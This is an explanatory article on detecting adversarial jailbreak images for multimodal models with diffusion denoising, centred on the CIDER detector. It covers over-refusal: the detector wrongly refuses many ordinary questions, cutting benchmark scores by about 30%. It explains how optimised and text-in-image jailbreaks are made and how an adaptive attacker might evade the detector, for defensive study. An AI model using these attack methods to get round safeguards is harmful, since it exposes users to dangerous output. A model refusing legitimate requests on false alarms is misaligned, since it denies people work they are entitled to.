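# Detecting adversarial jailbreak images by denoising or regenerating them with diffusion models

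## What is an adversarial jailbreak image, and why might denoising expose it?

An adversarial jailbreak image is a picture that leads an AI model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. These images target multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and a jailbreak is any input that gets around this training. Some jailbreak images contain a harmful message that a person can see, either as text or in what a photograph shows. Others look like ordinary photos or coloured static, and work because an algorithm adjusted their pixels until the model complied.

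Several research groups have tried to detect these pixel-adjusted images with diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. The defence adds random noise to a picture, has a diffusion model remove the noise, and then either uses the cleaned picture or checks how much it changed. This relies on a guess that the adversarial pixel changes are more fragile than the rest of the picture.

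### How a multimodal model reads an image

Most multimodal models have an image encoder, a projector and a language model. In the common design that Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*, the encoder cuts the picture into square patches of perhaps 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and then refines each list using all the others. The projector, a small network, converts these lists into "visual tokens", which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the visual tokens and the user's words as one sequence and generates its answer.

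*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that used a single learned matrix to convert each image vector to the same length as a word vector. Its image encoder came from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer system with a similar design, in which a two-layer network compresses each two-by-two block of features from the vision encoder into one token for the large language model. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), the later Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text, images and video rather than having vision added to a text model. It still passes each picture through a vision encoder first.

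So the language model receives vectors instead of pixels. These vectors occupy positions where word vectors would normally go, but they don't have to correspond to any word.

### Why an image can undo a refusal

Developers usually start from a language model that has already learned from text when to refuse. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of multimodal attacks and defences, identifies this mismatch as what attackers exploit.

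Some of a multimodal model's vulnerability comes from the vision training itself. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same harmful instructions, without images, to multimodal models and the language models they were built on. Vicuna-7B complied with 3.3% of the instructions, and the version of LLaVA built on it complied with 6.5%. Llama 2 complied with none, while MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, complied with 19%. The vision training data contained some harmful examples, but removing the ones the researchers found and retraining LLaVA lowered its compliance only to 5.8%.

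Adding an image can weaken refusals further. Earlier studies found that even a blank or irrelevant image can lead a model to answer requests it refuses as text alone. Building on these findings, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured how far image vectors lie from text vectors inside a handful of open models. This gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of unsafe answers. That would be weak evidence alone because it covers so few models, but they also trained models with a penalty on the gap, and the unsafe rate fell by up to 16.3%. *VLM-Guard* (2025) offers a compatible explanation, that the gap blurs a distinction between harmful and harmless queries which the text-only model draws clearly. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) summarises other failure analyses, which found that image-derived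 states fall outside the region where the language model's safety mechanism activates.

Harmless pictures seem less likely to jailbreak recent models. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested 313 harmful prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On most of them, the prompts rarely succeeded alone or with an unrelated benign picture, but images designed for the attack raised the success rate substantially.

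### Optimised jailbreak images

An optimised jailbreak image comes from a search over pixel values. Write q for the harmful query, a for the answer the attacker wants, and x for the image. The model gives a some probability p(a | q, x), and the attacker looks for the image that makes it as high as possible:

x* = argmin over x of −log p(a | q, x)

The penalty −log p shrinks as the answer becomes more likely, from about 4.6 when p is 0.01 to about 0.1 when p is 0.9. Attackers usually have the model's gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each pixel affects the penalty. An algorithm can therefore adjust all the pixels together in small steps.

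*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) states the same goal as maximising log p, summed over many pairs of query and answer. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the detector CIDER, writes the goal as a minimisation but omits the minus sign. This is evidently a slip, because the formula as printed would find the image least likely to produce the answer.

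The attacker's target text need not be a complete harmful answer. Niu and colleagues used an affirmative opening sentence, and found that attacks succeeded more often as its likelihood rose. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) optimised an image without a query, only to make 66 derogatory sentences more likely as output from MiniGPT-4, an early open system. They then paired the image with 40 harmful instructions on a wider range of subjects and manually reviewed ten answers to each. The percentages below are the shares of harmful answers.

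| Subject of the request | Harmless image | Optimised, change of at most 16/255 | Optimised, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Malice towards humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The limit of 16/255 means that no colour value may change by more than 16 steps on its scale of 255, so the original picture stays easily recognisable. MiniGPT-4 was easy to attack, since it gave harmful answers to half the requests about violence even with a harmless picture attached. It is more striking that the image worked on such a wide range of requests, because none of the 66 sentences concerned murder or arson.

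Pixels suit this kind of search better than words do. Qi and colleagues calculate that a 224 by 224 pixel image, which fills 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, has about 10^362,507 possible values, while 32 words from a vocabulary of ten thousand have at most 10^128. Pixel values also vary almost smoothly, whereas a text search has to jump from word to word. Their text attack used about twelve times as much computation and was less successful, though they caution that better text search could narrow the difference.

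An attack's success depends a good deal on how freely the attacker can alter the image. Niu and colleagues optimised an image on 25 requests, with no limit on how much its pixels could change, and it succeeded on 92% of 100 unseen requests against a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2. They also tried the harder task of finding a small change that would work when added to unseen images. Its success rate on unseen images and requests ranged from 0 to 38%, depending on the type of harm.

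The search normally needs the model's weights, so it threatens open models first. Researchers disagree about whether an image made on one model works on another. Niu and colleagues reported success rates of 28 to 59% on four models they had not optimised against. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that images optimised on a set of eight models jailbroke all eight, but none outside the set. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes poor transfer to images that fit the quirks of the model used to make them, and reports a method with much better transfer. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives some protection, but less than it seemed to in 2024.

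### Structured jailbreak images

An attacker can make a structured jailbreak image without such a search. *FigStep* (2023) introduced a well-known version that renders the harmful request as text inside a picture. Chen and colleagues describe later variants that use transformed text, collages of many small pictures, and scenes that supply a false context for the request. Because the attacker needs only ordinary user access, these images are the more practical threat to commercial services.

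A denoiser that preserves a picture's content will also preserve the harm in a structured image, because the harm is in what the picture shows. The harmful effect of an optimised image, however, comes from a pattern that could disappear without a viewer noticing.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A detector can measure a change in how a model interprets a picture by comparing embeddings, the vectors (lists of numbers) that encoders produce to represent meaning. Encoders such as CLIP learn from many captioned pictures to place a picture and a matching text close together in a shared space. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they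 point in opposite directions.

In an invented example with two-entry embeddings, the user's text is (3, 4) and the picture is (4, 3). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If denoising moves the picture's embedding to (5, 0), the similarity falls to 15/25, or 0.60. The similarity drop, which is the value before denoising minus the value after, is then 0.36. A picture whose embedding hardly moved would show a drop near zero. Real embeddings have many more entries, such as the 2,048 or 4,096 in *Ovis-Embedding*.

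### Adding noise and taking it away

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) defines a diffusion model as a generative model that learns to reverse a process of gradual noising. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and denoises step by step. To clean an existing picture, it can start partway, from a version of the picture with some noise added. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used this method to build a defence called DiffPure. Its two steps, adding noise and then removing it, are now the standard form of diffusion purification.

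First comes the noise:

x(t) = √α(t)·x + √(1−α(t))·ε

Here x is the incoming picture, ε is random noise drawn separately for every pixel, and t is the stopping point on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so the picture fades and the noise gets stronger. When α is 0.75, the picture has a weight of about 0.87 and the noise a weight of 0.5. In the second step, the diffusion model reconstructs a clean picture from x(t). It has learned what natural pictures look like, so it fills in plausible detail where the noise has obscured the original.

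A rough calculation shows why this might disable an attack. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the limit of 16/255 from Qi and colleagues' experiment becomes about 0.13, and multiplying by 0.87 fades it to about 0.11. Noise with a typical size of 0.5 is more than four times larger. This comparison somewhat overstates the defence's effect because it considers one pixel at a time. An optimised pattern spans many thousands of pixels that push in a common direction, so it can partly survive noise much larger than the change to any single pixel, just as the outline of a dog does.

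Nie and colleagues support the idea with two theorems. The first states that the statistical distributions of clean and attacked pictures grow closer as noise is added, until they coincide. The second puts an upper bound on the distance between the purified picture and the clean original. This bound is the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with t. At t = 0, the attacked picture comes back unchanged. At a large t, the noise wipes out the attack but also the picture's content, so the diffusion model may return a convincing picture of something else. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the same trade-off. Nie and colleagues expected a fairly small t to remove the attack while keeping the content, since adversarial changes are usually small. Neither theorem guarantees that a particular attacked picture comes out harmless.

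### Cleaning the picture or raising an alarm

Denoising defences began with the intuition that optimised changes to a picture are more fragile than its content. Qi and colleagues tested this early on with MiniGPT-4, using 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. With a harmless picture, an automatic classifier found at least one toxic attribute in 34.8% of the outputs. An optimised image with no limits on its pixels raised the share to 66.0%. Purifying the image lowered the share to between 31.0% and 33.8% at the three noise weights they tried (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), so the attack had effectively stopped working.

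Purification worked less consistently against the faintest attack, which had a limit of 16/255. That attack had raised the share to 53.6%, and purification lowered it to 37.5% at the middle noise weight but only to about 48 or 50% at the other two. If noise simply masked the attacker's pattern, the smallest change should have been the easiest to remove.

A defender can use this fragility in two ways. The first is to denoise every picture and give the model only the cleaned version, though this may remove details the model needs from harmless pictures. The second is to compare each picture before and after denoising and flag it if its match with the user's text, or the model's interpretation of it, changes sharply. CIDER works this way. Harmless pictures then reach the model unaltered unless the detector flags them by mistake, in which case the user gets a refusal.

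Purification and detection also have different requirements for the denoiser. Purification fails if enough of the attack survives to work, while detection needs only a measurable shift. But a detector misses any attack that doesn't affect the quantity it compares, even if denoising would have disabled that attack completely.

### How researchers keep score

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful answer. Researchers differ on what counts as harmful. Zong and colleagues counted any reply that lacked a stock refusal phrase. Chen and colleagues had a language model grade each reply for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness, and counted a score of at least half the maximum as a success. Niu and colleagues included replies that merely repeated or rephrased the request. They reported a 59% success rate on MiniGPT-v2, but 25% of attempts produced directly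 harmful content. On InstructBLIP, the figures were 33% and 6%. The same model can also refuse a request once and answer it on the next try. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore assign each input a probability of success instead of a yes or no.

A detector's detection rate is the share of attack inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

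A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly in deployment because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 images are attacks, and a detector catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It will flag 80 attacks and 4,995 benign images.

All these figures depend on how much the attacker knows. In the simplest test, researchers optimise images against an undefended model and then test them against the defence. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against the whole system, including the denoiser. This is difficult with diffusion because the attacker must compute gradients back through every denoising step, which takes more memory as the number of steps grows. Nie and colleagues note that earlier papers on purification avoided this problem by using approximate gradients or gradient-free attacks, and they used the adjoint method to keep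 memory constant. Qi and colleagues' test of purification was not adaptive. They made their images against MiniGPT-4 alone, and warned that the defence might falter against an attack designed to beat it. Against a detector, an adaptive attacker has to make the model comply while keeping the similarity drop below the alarm threshold, and a detection rate from a non-adaptive test doesn't show whether one image can do both.

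## How does a detector turn denoising into an alarm?

CIDER (Cross-modality Information Detector) is a separate program that checks each request before the multimodal model receives it. Xu and colleagues presented it at the EMNLP conference in November 2024. It denoises images with a diffusion model and uses the text and image encoders from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. CIDER doesn't need the protected model's weights or answers, so a company could put the same detector in front of any model.

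### The procedure

CIDER first embeds the user's text and the incoming picture and calculates their cosine similarity. It then denoises the picture for 350 iterations. After every 50, it embeds the partly denoised version and compares that with the text. This gives seven similarity drops, one for each checkpoint. Write t for the text's embedding, e₀ for the original picture's, and eₖ for the picture's after k iterations. CIDER raises the alarm if

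cos(t, e₀) − cos(t, eₖ) > τ for at least one k in {50, 100, …, 350}

where τ is a threshold that the designers fix in advance. If the alarm goes off, the user gets a stock refusal. Otherwise the model receives the original picture and text.

The table below follows two pictures through the checkpoints with the same harmful request and a threshold of 0.030. All the numbers are invented.

| Iterations | Optimised image: similarity | Drop | Ordinary photo: similarity | Drop |
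|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | – | 0.200 | – |
| 50 | 0.232 | 0.008 | 0.201 | −0.001 |
| 100 | 0.221 | 0.019 | 0.198 | 0.002 |
| 150 | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.197 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.196 | 0.044 | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 250 | 0.190 | 0.050 | 0.196 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 0.187 | 0.053 | 0.192 | 0.008 |
| 350 | 0.185 | 0.055 | 0.190 | 0.010 |

The optimised image's drop crosses the threshold at 150 iterations, so CIDER refuses the request. The photo's largest drop is 0.010, so CIDER lets it through. At 50 iterations the photo moves slightly closer to the text, which gives a negative drop, and a negative drop of any size can't raise the alarm.

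The detector raises an alarm if any of the seven drops crosses τ, which amounts to comparing the largest drop with τ. The designers therefore don't have to pick a single denoising strength that suits every attack.

CIDER doesn't strictly need a diffusion model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Blind, Not Weak* that its released code also supports DnCNN, a neural network that cleans the picture once and so gives only one drop to check. The encoders are harder to replace, because text and picture embeddings can be compared only if they share a space. Zhang and colleagues discovered after testing that their own version of CIDER had used the wrong embedding space, and they warn that their published scores for it predate the correction.

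### Why a drop works better than raw similarity

Xu and colleagues based the design on a small study of how harmful requests relate to clean and optimised images. They took 40 harmful requests from *HarmBench* (2024), a standard collection for testing whether models refuse. They paired each with five optimised images that Qi and colleagues had made and five clean photos from ImageNet, a large photo collection. This gave 200 pairs of each kind.

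For almost every request, the optimised images had a higher similarity to the text than the clean photos did. But flagging every image above a fixed similarity doesn't work well, because the typical similarity varies a lot from one request to another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a request about malware has a similarity of 0.15 with a clean photo and 0.19 with an optimised image, while a request about fraud has 0.21 and 0.25. The optimised image scores 0.04 higher both times, but a cutoff of 0.20 would miss it in the malware case and flag the clean photo in the fraud case.

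Detection works by comparing an optimised image with a clean one paired with the same request. A deployed detector has only the picture the user sent, so CIDER uses a denoised version in place of the clean one. It measures how similar each version is to the request and subtracts one similarity from the other, which cancels any baseline due to the request's wording.

In the study, the optimised images' similarity to the harmful requests fell steadily as denoising went on, while the clean photos' similarity changed less. The size of the drop therefore separated the two groups better than the raw similarity had.

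Xu and colleagues also gave the denoised images to the multimodal model, and a significant number of the harmful requests still succeeded. So a drop in similarity doesn't show that the attack has stopped working.

The 200 pairs are less evidence than they seem, since each group contains only five pictures and one optimised image with an odd embedding would affect 40 pairs. Qi and colleagues started their limited attacks from a single photo of a panda and their unlimited ones from random noise, so several of the five optimised images could be altered versions of that photo. Xu and colleagues don't describe the clean photos as the originals of the optimised images, so some of the difference in similarity could come from what the pictures show. Comparing each optimised image with its own original would have removed this doubt.

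### Setting the threshold

Xu and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at clean pictures only. For any candidate τ, they calculated a passing rate:

r = (clean pairs with a drop below τ) / (all clean pairs)

CIDER's developers tested passing rates from 80% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, compared the share of attacks caught with the share of clean pairs flagged, and chose 95%. Zhang and colleagues report that the released code works the same way, and they describe τ as in effect a budget for false alarms.

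A passing rate of 95% implies a false positive rate of 5%, but only for pairs like the ones in the calibration. Xu and colleagues' formula pairs clean pictures with harmful requests. Honest users rarely send that combination, and a false alarm on it does little damage because the model should refuse the request anyway. False alarms matter more when someone asks an ordinary question about an ordinary picture, but the calibration contains no such pairs.

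Ordinary questions could well produce larger drops. A request for malware barely matches a photo of a dog, so denoising the photo can't make the match much worse. The question "What breed is this dog?" matches the photo closely, but part of that match may depend on fur and ear shape, which denoising can blur. If the similarity fell from 0.30 to 0.26, the drop of 0.04 would exceed the threshold in the invented example above. The user would then get a refusal, even though the same photo passed easily with a harmful request.

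Xu and colleagues don't report the drops for ordinary questions, but they found that CIDER lowered models' scores on a benchmark of everyday visual tasks by about 30%. One possible cause is that the questions used for calibration differ from those used in practice, which could be fixed by calibrating on a sample of real users' questions. Zhang and colleagues partly did this by setting the threshold for their version on harmless requests. However, if ordinary questions cause larger drops, keeping the false positive rate at 5% would require a higher τ, and CIDER would catch fewer attacks.

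Another possible problem is that the formula refers to one denoised picture per pair, but the detector checks seven. Suppose τ lets 95% of clean pairs through at each checkpoint. If the seven drops were independent, only 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of clean pairs would pass all of them. The actual share would be higher because neighbouring checkpoints produce similar pictures. Designers can avoid the problem by calibrating τ on each pair's largest drop. It is unclear from the paper's formula whether Xu and colleagues did this.

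The threshold may also depend on only a few pictures. If the calibration used the same 200 clean pairs as the first study, the ten largest drops set the threshold, and all ten came from five photos.

### Does the image contain the harmful request?

According to Xu and colleagues, the similarity drops because denoising removes content that the attack added to the picture. They say the optimisation writes the request's main harmful content into the pixels, which brings the picture's embedding closer to the request's. Removing that content moves the embedding away again.

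This can't be literally true of the images in their study. Qi and colleagues optimised those images on 66 derogatory sentences without any user request, so the images contain no information about the requests that Xu and colleagues later paired with them. Many of those requests were also probably about very different subjects from the 66 sentences. Hate speech is one type of request within one of *HarmBench*'s seven categories. Other types include defeating CAPTCHAs, reproducing copyrighted lyrics, making chemical weapons and committing fraud.

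A weaker version of the explanation could still be right. Qi and colleagues compare their attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by adjusting its input instead of its weights. They think the image gives the model a few compressed examples of harmful behaviour and so puts it into a generally harmful mode. If so, the image might carry a broad harmful meaning that brings it closer to all kinds of harmful requests.

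Even so, Qi and colleagues' objective does not directly reward closeness to harmful text. An image could make the derogatory sentences more likely through patterns that the encoder does not map to any recognisable meaning.

Xu and colleagues could test the weaker version with data they already have. If the images carry the meaning of the derogatory sentences, their similarity drops should be largest for requests about harassment and hate speech, and smallest for requests about song lyrics. The paper doesn't break the drops down by category.

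One later result fits the authors' explanation somewhat better. CIDER caught a larger share of the images from Niu and colleagues' attack, which does include harmful requests in its objective. But that attack also alters images differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the requests.

### Does denoising move any unusual image?

An alternative explanation does not involve harmful meaning. A diffusion model trained on normal pictures may barely change such pictures but make unusual ones look more normal. An optimised image is unusual, so denoising would shift its embedding.

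Researchers were using this effect to find unusual images before CIDER existed. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes a method that adds noise to an image at a range of strengths, reconstructs it each time with a diffusion model, and measures how far the reconstructions differ from the input. In one example, the diffusion model was trained only on photos of celebrities' faces, and the unusual image was a house number. The method closely resembles CIDER's series of checkpoints, but it involves no text or harmful content. *Diffusion Denoising Process for Perceptron Bias in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) similarly explains that diffusion models suit this task because they can keep familiar data relatively unchanged while moving unfamiliar data towards the region where familiar data is dense.

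Pixel-level attacks also displace embeddings when they have no harmful target. *Robust CLIP* (2024) describes an algorithm that altered 500 ImageNet photos to distort their CLIP embeddings. The embeddings were heavily distorted even though no colour value changed by more than 4/255, a quarter of the tightest limit in Qi and colleagues' attack. If denoising undoes a change like that, the embedding will move a long way back.

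*Beyond False Stability* (2026) shows that random noise alone, without a diffusion model, can move attacked images' CLIP embeddings back towards those of clean images. The two groups started far apart. As the researchers added more noise, the attacked images' embeddings moved towards those of clean images with the same amount of noise, until the groups overlapped. But strong noise also moved the clean images' embeddings a long way, so a detector that only added noise might struggle to tell the groups apart by how far they moved. A diffusion model may keep clean images' embeddings near their starting point by repairing the picture.

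The effect may reverse when the noise is weak. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) argues that attacked images can be "falsely stable", meaning that a little random noise moves their embeddings less than those of clean images. A small amount of noise n changes the embedding by roughly J(x)·n, where J(x) is a table of how strongly each entry of the embedding responds to each pixel. The attack has pushed the image to a point where the encoder responds mainly to one pattern of pixel changes. Random noise spreads over all patterns and contains very little of that one, so the embedding hardly moves. A clean image has no such dominant pattern. If this argument carries over to jailbreak images, very light denoising could miss an attack that stronger denoising would reveal, which is another reason to check several strengths.

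These studies make it plausible that an optimised image's embedding moves a long way under denoising. They don't explain why it moves away from the harmful request. To see the difference, scale every embedding to length 1. The similarity drop then equals

|e₀ − eₖ| · cos θ

where |e₀ − eₖ| is the distance the picture's embedding has moved, and θ is the angle between the text's embedding and the vector e₀ − eₖ, which points from the denoised picture back to the original. A large drop needs both a long movement and a suitable direction.

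In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.03 with any given text. A random movement of length 0.2, for example, would change the similarity by only about 0.006, and half the time it would raise it. Xu and colleagues found that the similarity consistently fell, so a long movement in a random direction can't fully explain the drop.

The rival explanation must therefore also assume that unusual images lie closer than normal photos to text in general. That is plausible, because there is a gap between image and text embeddings, and an attack that pushes a picture away from other images might happen to push it towards the text. Coloured static also has no subject that could conflict with a request about malware, unlike a clear photo of a dog. Xu and colleagues' comparison can't rule this out, because every text in it was a harmful request, and the images may also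 have been closer to harmless text, such as a question about gardening.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the two by varying the picture and the text independently. They would make several versions of perhaps a hundred ordinary photos, including a normal jailbreak image and one made with the same algorithm and limit on pixel changes but a harmless target, such as making the model more likely to produce weather reports. They would also need unusual pictures that nobody had attacked, such as X-rays and line drawings. They would run each picture through the detector with harmful requests and with harmless requests of similar length and form.

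| Picture and text | Drop if the image carries harmful meaning | Drop if denoising moves any unusual image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo, harmful request | Small | Small |
| Jailbreak image, harmful request | Large | Large |
| Jailbreak image, harmless request | Small | Large |
| Image optimised for weather reports, harmful request | Small | Large |
| X-ray or line drawing, harmful request | Small | Large |

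Xu and colleagues' study covers only the first two rows, where the predictions agree. The image optimised for weather reports is the most informative addition because it has the same kind of pixel changes as a jailbreak image but no harmful target.

The researchers should also record how far each picture's embedding moves, regardless of the text. They could follow *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), which describes comparing the embeddings of attacked and purified images with those of other images in MiniGPT-4's encoder, without a text request. Measuring both this distance and the similarity drop would show whether jailbreak images stand out because they move further than other unusual images or because they move in a particular direction.

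The result could well be a mixture, with the image's strangeness accounting for most of the distance and its harmful target for some of the direction. If harmful meaning causes most of the drop, the detector should rarely flag an X-ray uploaded with an innocent question. But medical scans, old documents and abstract art could all trigger refusals if strangeness is the main cause, and calibrating on ordinary photos would hide the problem.

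## How many attacks did it catch in its authors' tests, and at what cost?

CIDER flagged 79.69% of the attack inputs in the main test by its developers, Xu and colleagues. They ran the test in 2024 on the open multimodal models LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, and on OpenAI's GPT-4V. They also measured how often attacks still succeeded, how much time the detector added, and how much worse the protected models did on ordinary questions.

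### What the detection rate measures

The test paired 160 harmful requests from *HarmBench* with optimised images that Qi and colleagues had made. Xu and colleagues report 800 pairs, which would take five images per request. But the detection rate of 79.69% can't be a share of 800, since 637 detections would give 79.63% and 638 would give 79.75%. 510 detections out of 640 rounds to 79.69%, which suggests four images per request. Qi and colleagues made four images for each model they attacked, three of them from the same panda photo.

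The test therefore covers many requests but very few attack images. If the 640 pairs were independent, the detection rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. That margin applies only to new requests paired with the same four images, and the test gives little idea of how well CIDER would detect a fifth. The average also doesn't show how detection varied among the images. CIDER could reach 510 detections by catching every pair with three of the images and only 30 of the 160 pairs with the fourth, in which case an attacker would use images like the fourth.

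Two further tests used 800 pairs each. In the first, Xu and colleagues drew 200 requests at random from RedTeam-2k, a collection of 2,000 harmful questions, and CIDER flagged 81.37% of the pairs. This test again varied the requests more than the images. The second test used images from ImgJP, the attack by Niu and colleagues, and CIDER flagged 93.87% of the pairs. The second result is better evidence that CIDER generalises, because Qi and colleagues' images had been taken into account when the threshold was chosen, and ImgJP is a different attack.

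Xu and colleagues compared CIDER with JailGuard, a detector from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, which alters the input in several ways and raises an alarm if the model's answers differ too much. JailGuard's detection rate depended heavily on the model behind it:

| Detector | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| JailGuard with InstructBLIP | 32.25% |
| JailGuard with LLaVA-1.5 | 39.50% |
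| JailGuard with MiniGPT-4 | 69.50% |
| JailGuard with Qwen-VL | 77.50% |
| JailGuard with GPT-4V | 94.00% |
| CIDER, any model | 79.69% |

CIDER has a single detection rate because it doesn't use the protected model. This is an advantage with weakly aligned models, whose answers are of little use to JailGuard. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because Xu and colleagues don't report the two detectors' false positive rates on a common set of harmless inputs, and either detector could catch more attacks by raising more false alarms. The two detectors also may not have been tested on exactly the same inputs, since all five of JailGuard's percentages are possible with a total of 800 pairs, but four are impossible with 640.

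### Did fewer attacks succeed?

With CIDER in place, the attack success rate in the main test fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL had resisted the attack better to begin with, and ended at about 2% and 1%. The other two tests gave these attack success rates, in percent:

| Model | RedTeam-2k, no defence | RedTeam-2k, CIDER | ImgJP, no defence | ImgJP, CIDER |
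|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29.87 | 1.87 | 61.0 | 3.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 43.75 | 15.63 | 52.5 | 4.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 24.13 | 4.37 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 10.62 | 2.37 | 6.5 | 0.0 |

Attack success falls sharply almost everywhere, but the detection rate alone doesn't determine by how much. On RedTeam-2k, CIDER missed 18.63% of the pairs, and MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 15.63% of all pairs. If both figures come from the same pairs, about 84% of the missed attacks succeeded, nearly twice MiniGPT-4's undefended rate. In the main test with LLaVA-1.5, CIDER missed about 130 pairs and none succeeded, although 60% of all pairs had succeeded without a defence. The missed pairs were evidently not a random sample, so a detector that catches 80% of attacks can stop every successful attack on one model but miss the most dangerous ones on another.

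The optimised images may have contributed little to the 60% starting point for LLaVA-1.5. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the same model with 200 *HarmBench* requests. Two of CIDER's developers also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests as text alone and to 59% with a blank image attached. With three of Qi and colleagues' optimised images, the rate was between 48.5% and 58.5%, no higher than with the blank image.

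CIDER still blocked the pairs it flagged, but this result is little evidence of whether it can stop an attack that depends on optimised pixels. The attacker could also switch to a blank image, which denoising should hardly alter. CIDER would probably let it through, though Xu and colleagues report no such test.

These measurements are also somewhat noisy, so differences of a point or two between defences mean little. Xu and colleagues found that JailGuard slightly increased attack success on GPT-4V, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. In their set-up, JailGuard either triggered a refusal or passed on the original input, neither of which could make an attack work better. The increase presumably reflects models answering the same input differently from one run to the next.

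### The time it takes

CIDER added an average of 1.02 seconds per input. LLaVA-1.5 took 7.41 seconds instead of 6.39 to process a picture and a request and write up to 300 tokens, an increase of 16%. MiniGPT-4 took 37 seconds, so the same delay added only 3%. JailGuard took eight to nine times as long as the undefended model, because by default it has the model answer eight altered versions of each input.

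The delay doesn't grow with the length of the answer, since CIDER finishes before the model starts writing. It would be most noticeable in a service that gives short, fast answers.

### What ordinary users lose

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary use with MM-Vet (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 200 images and 218 questions. The questions test recognition, knowledge, reading text, spatial awareness, writing and maths, often several at once. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer, so a stock refusal should score close to 0.

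Xu and colleagues report that CIDER lowered performance by about 30% overall. Weng and colleagues published scores that imply a larger loss for the four open models. The scores they give with CIDER match those in Xu and colleagues' paper.

| Model | MM-Vet score, no defence | With CIDER | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.6 | 19.1 | 38% |
| Qwen-VL | 49.2 | 29.2 | 41% |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 22.7 | 13.0 | 43% |
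| InstructBLIP | 26.1 | 12.7 | 51% |

Weng and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.6, whose score fell by only 14%. This is odd, because CIDER should refuse the same questions whichever model it protects, and the two LLaVA versions had almost identical scores without it. Either the two versions scored points on quite different questions, or the tests differed in some way.

The loss was mainly in recognition, knowledge and writing. Xu and colleagues found little effect on reading text, spatial awareness and maths. For maths, this is partly because scores were already low. Yu and colleagues had found that small open models of this kind scored around 4 to 12% on maths, compared with about 30% on recognition. Low scores don't explain the result for spatial awareness, where the same models scored about 20%, roughly the same as for writing. CIDER may have flagged fewer of the spatial awareness pictures.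 A more capable model's scores could fall further on maths and reading text, as GPT-4V scored 59% and 68% on them.

### How the loss fits with a 95% pass rate

CIDER passes unflagged inputs to the model unchanged, so the lost marks must come almost entirely from refusals. A variant that answered flagged inputs using the denoised image, instead of refusing, hardly lowered the scores, which supports this. If questions the model would have got right and wrong were equally likely to be refused, a 30% loss means that CIDER refused about 65 of the 218 questions, compared with about 11 at a 5% false positive rate.

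Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to CIDER rejecting a task outright once it flags the image. That explains why each false alarm loses all the marks for its task, but not why there were so many false alarms.

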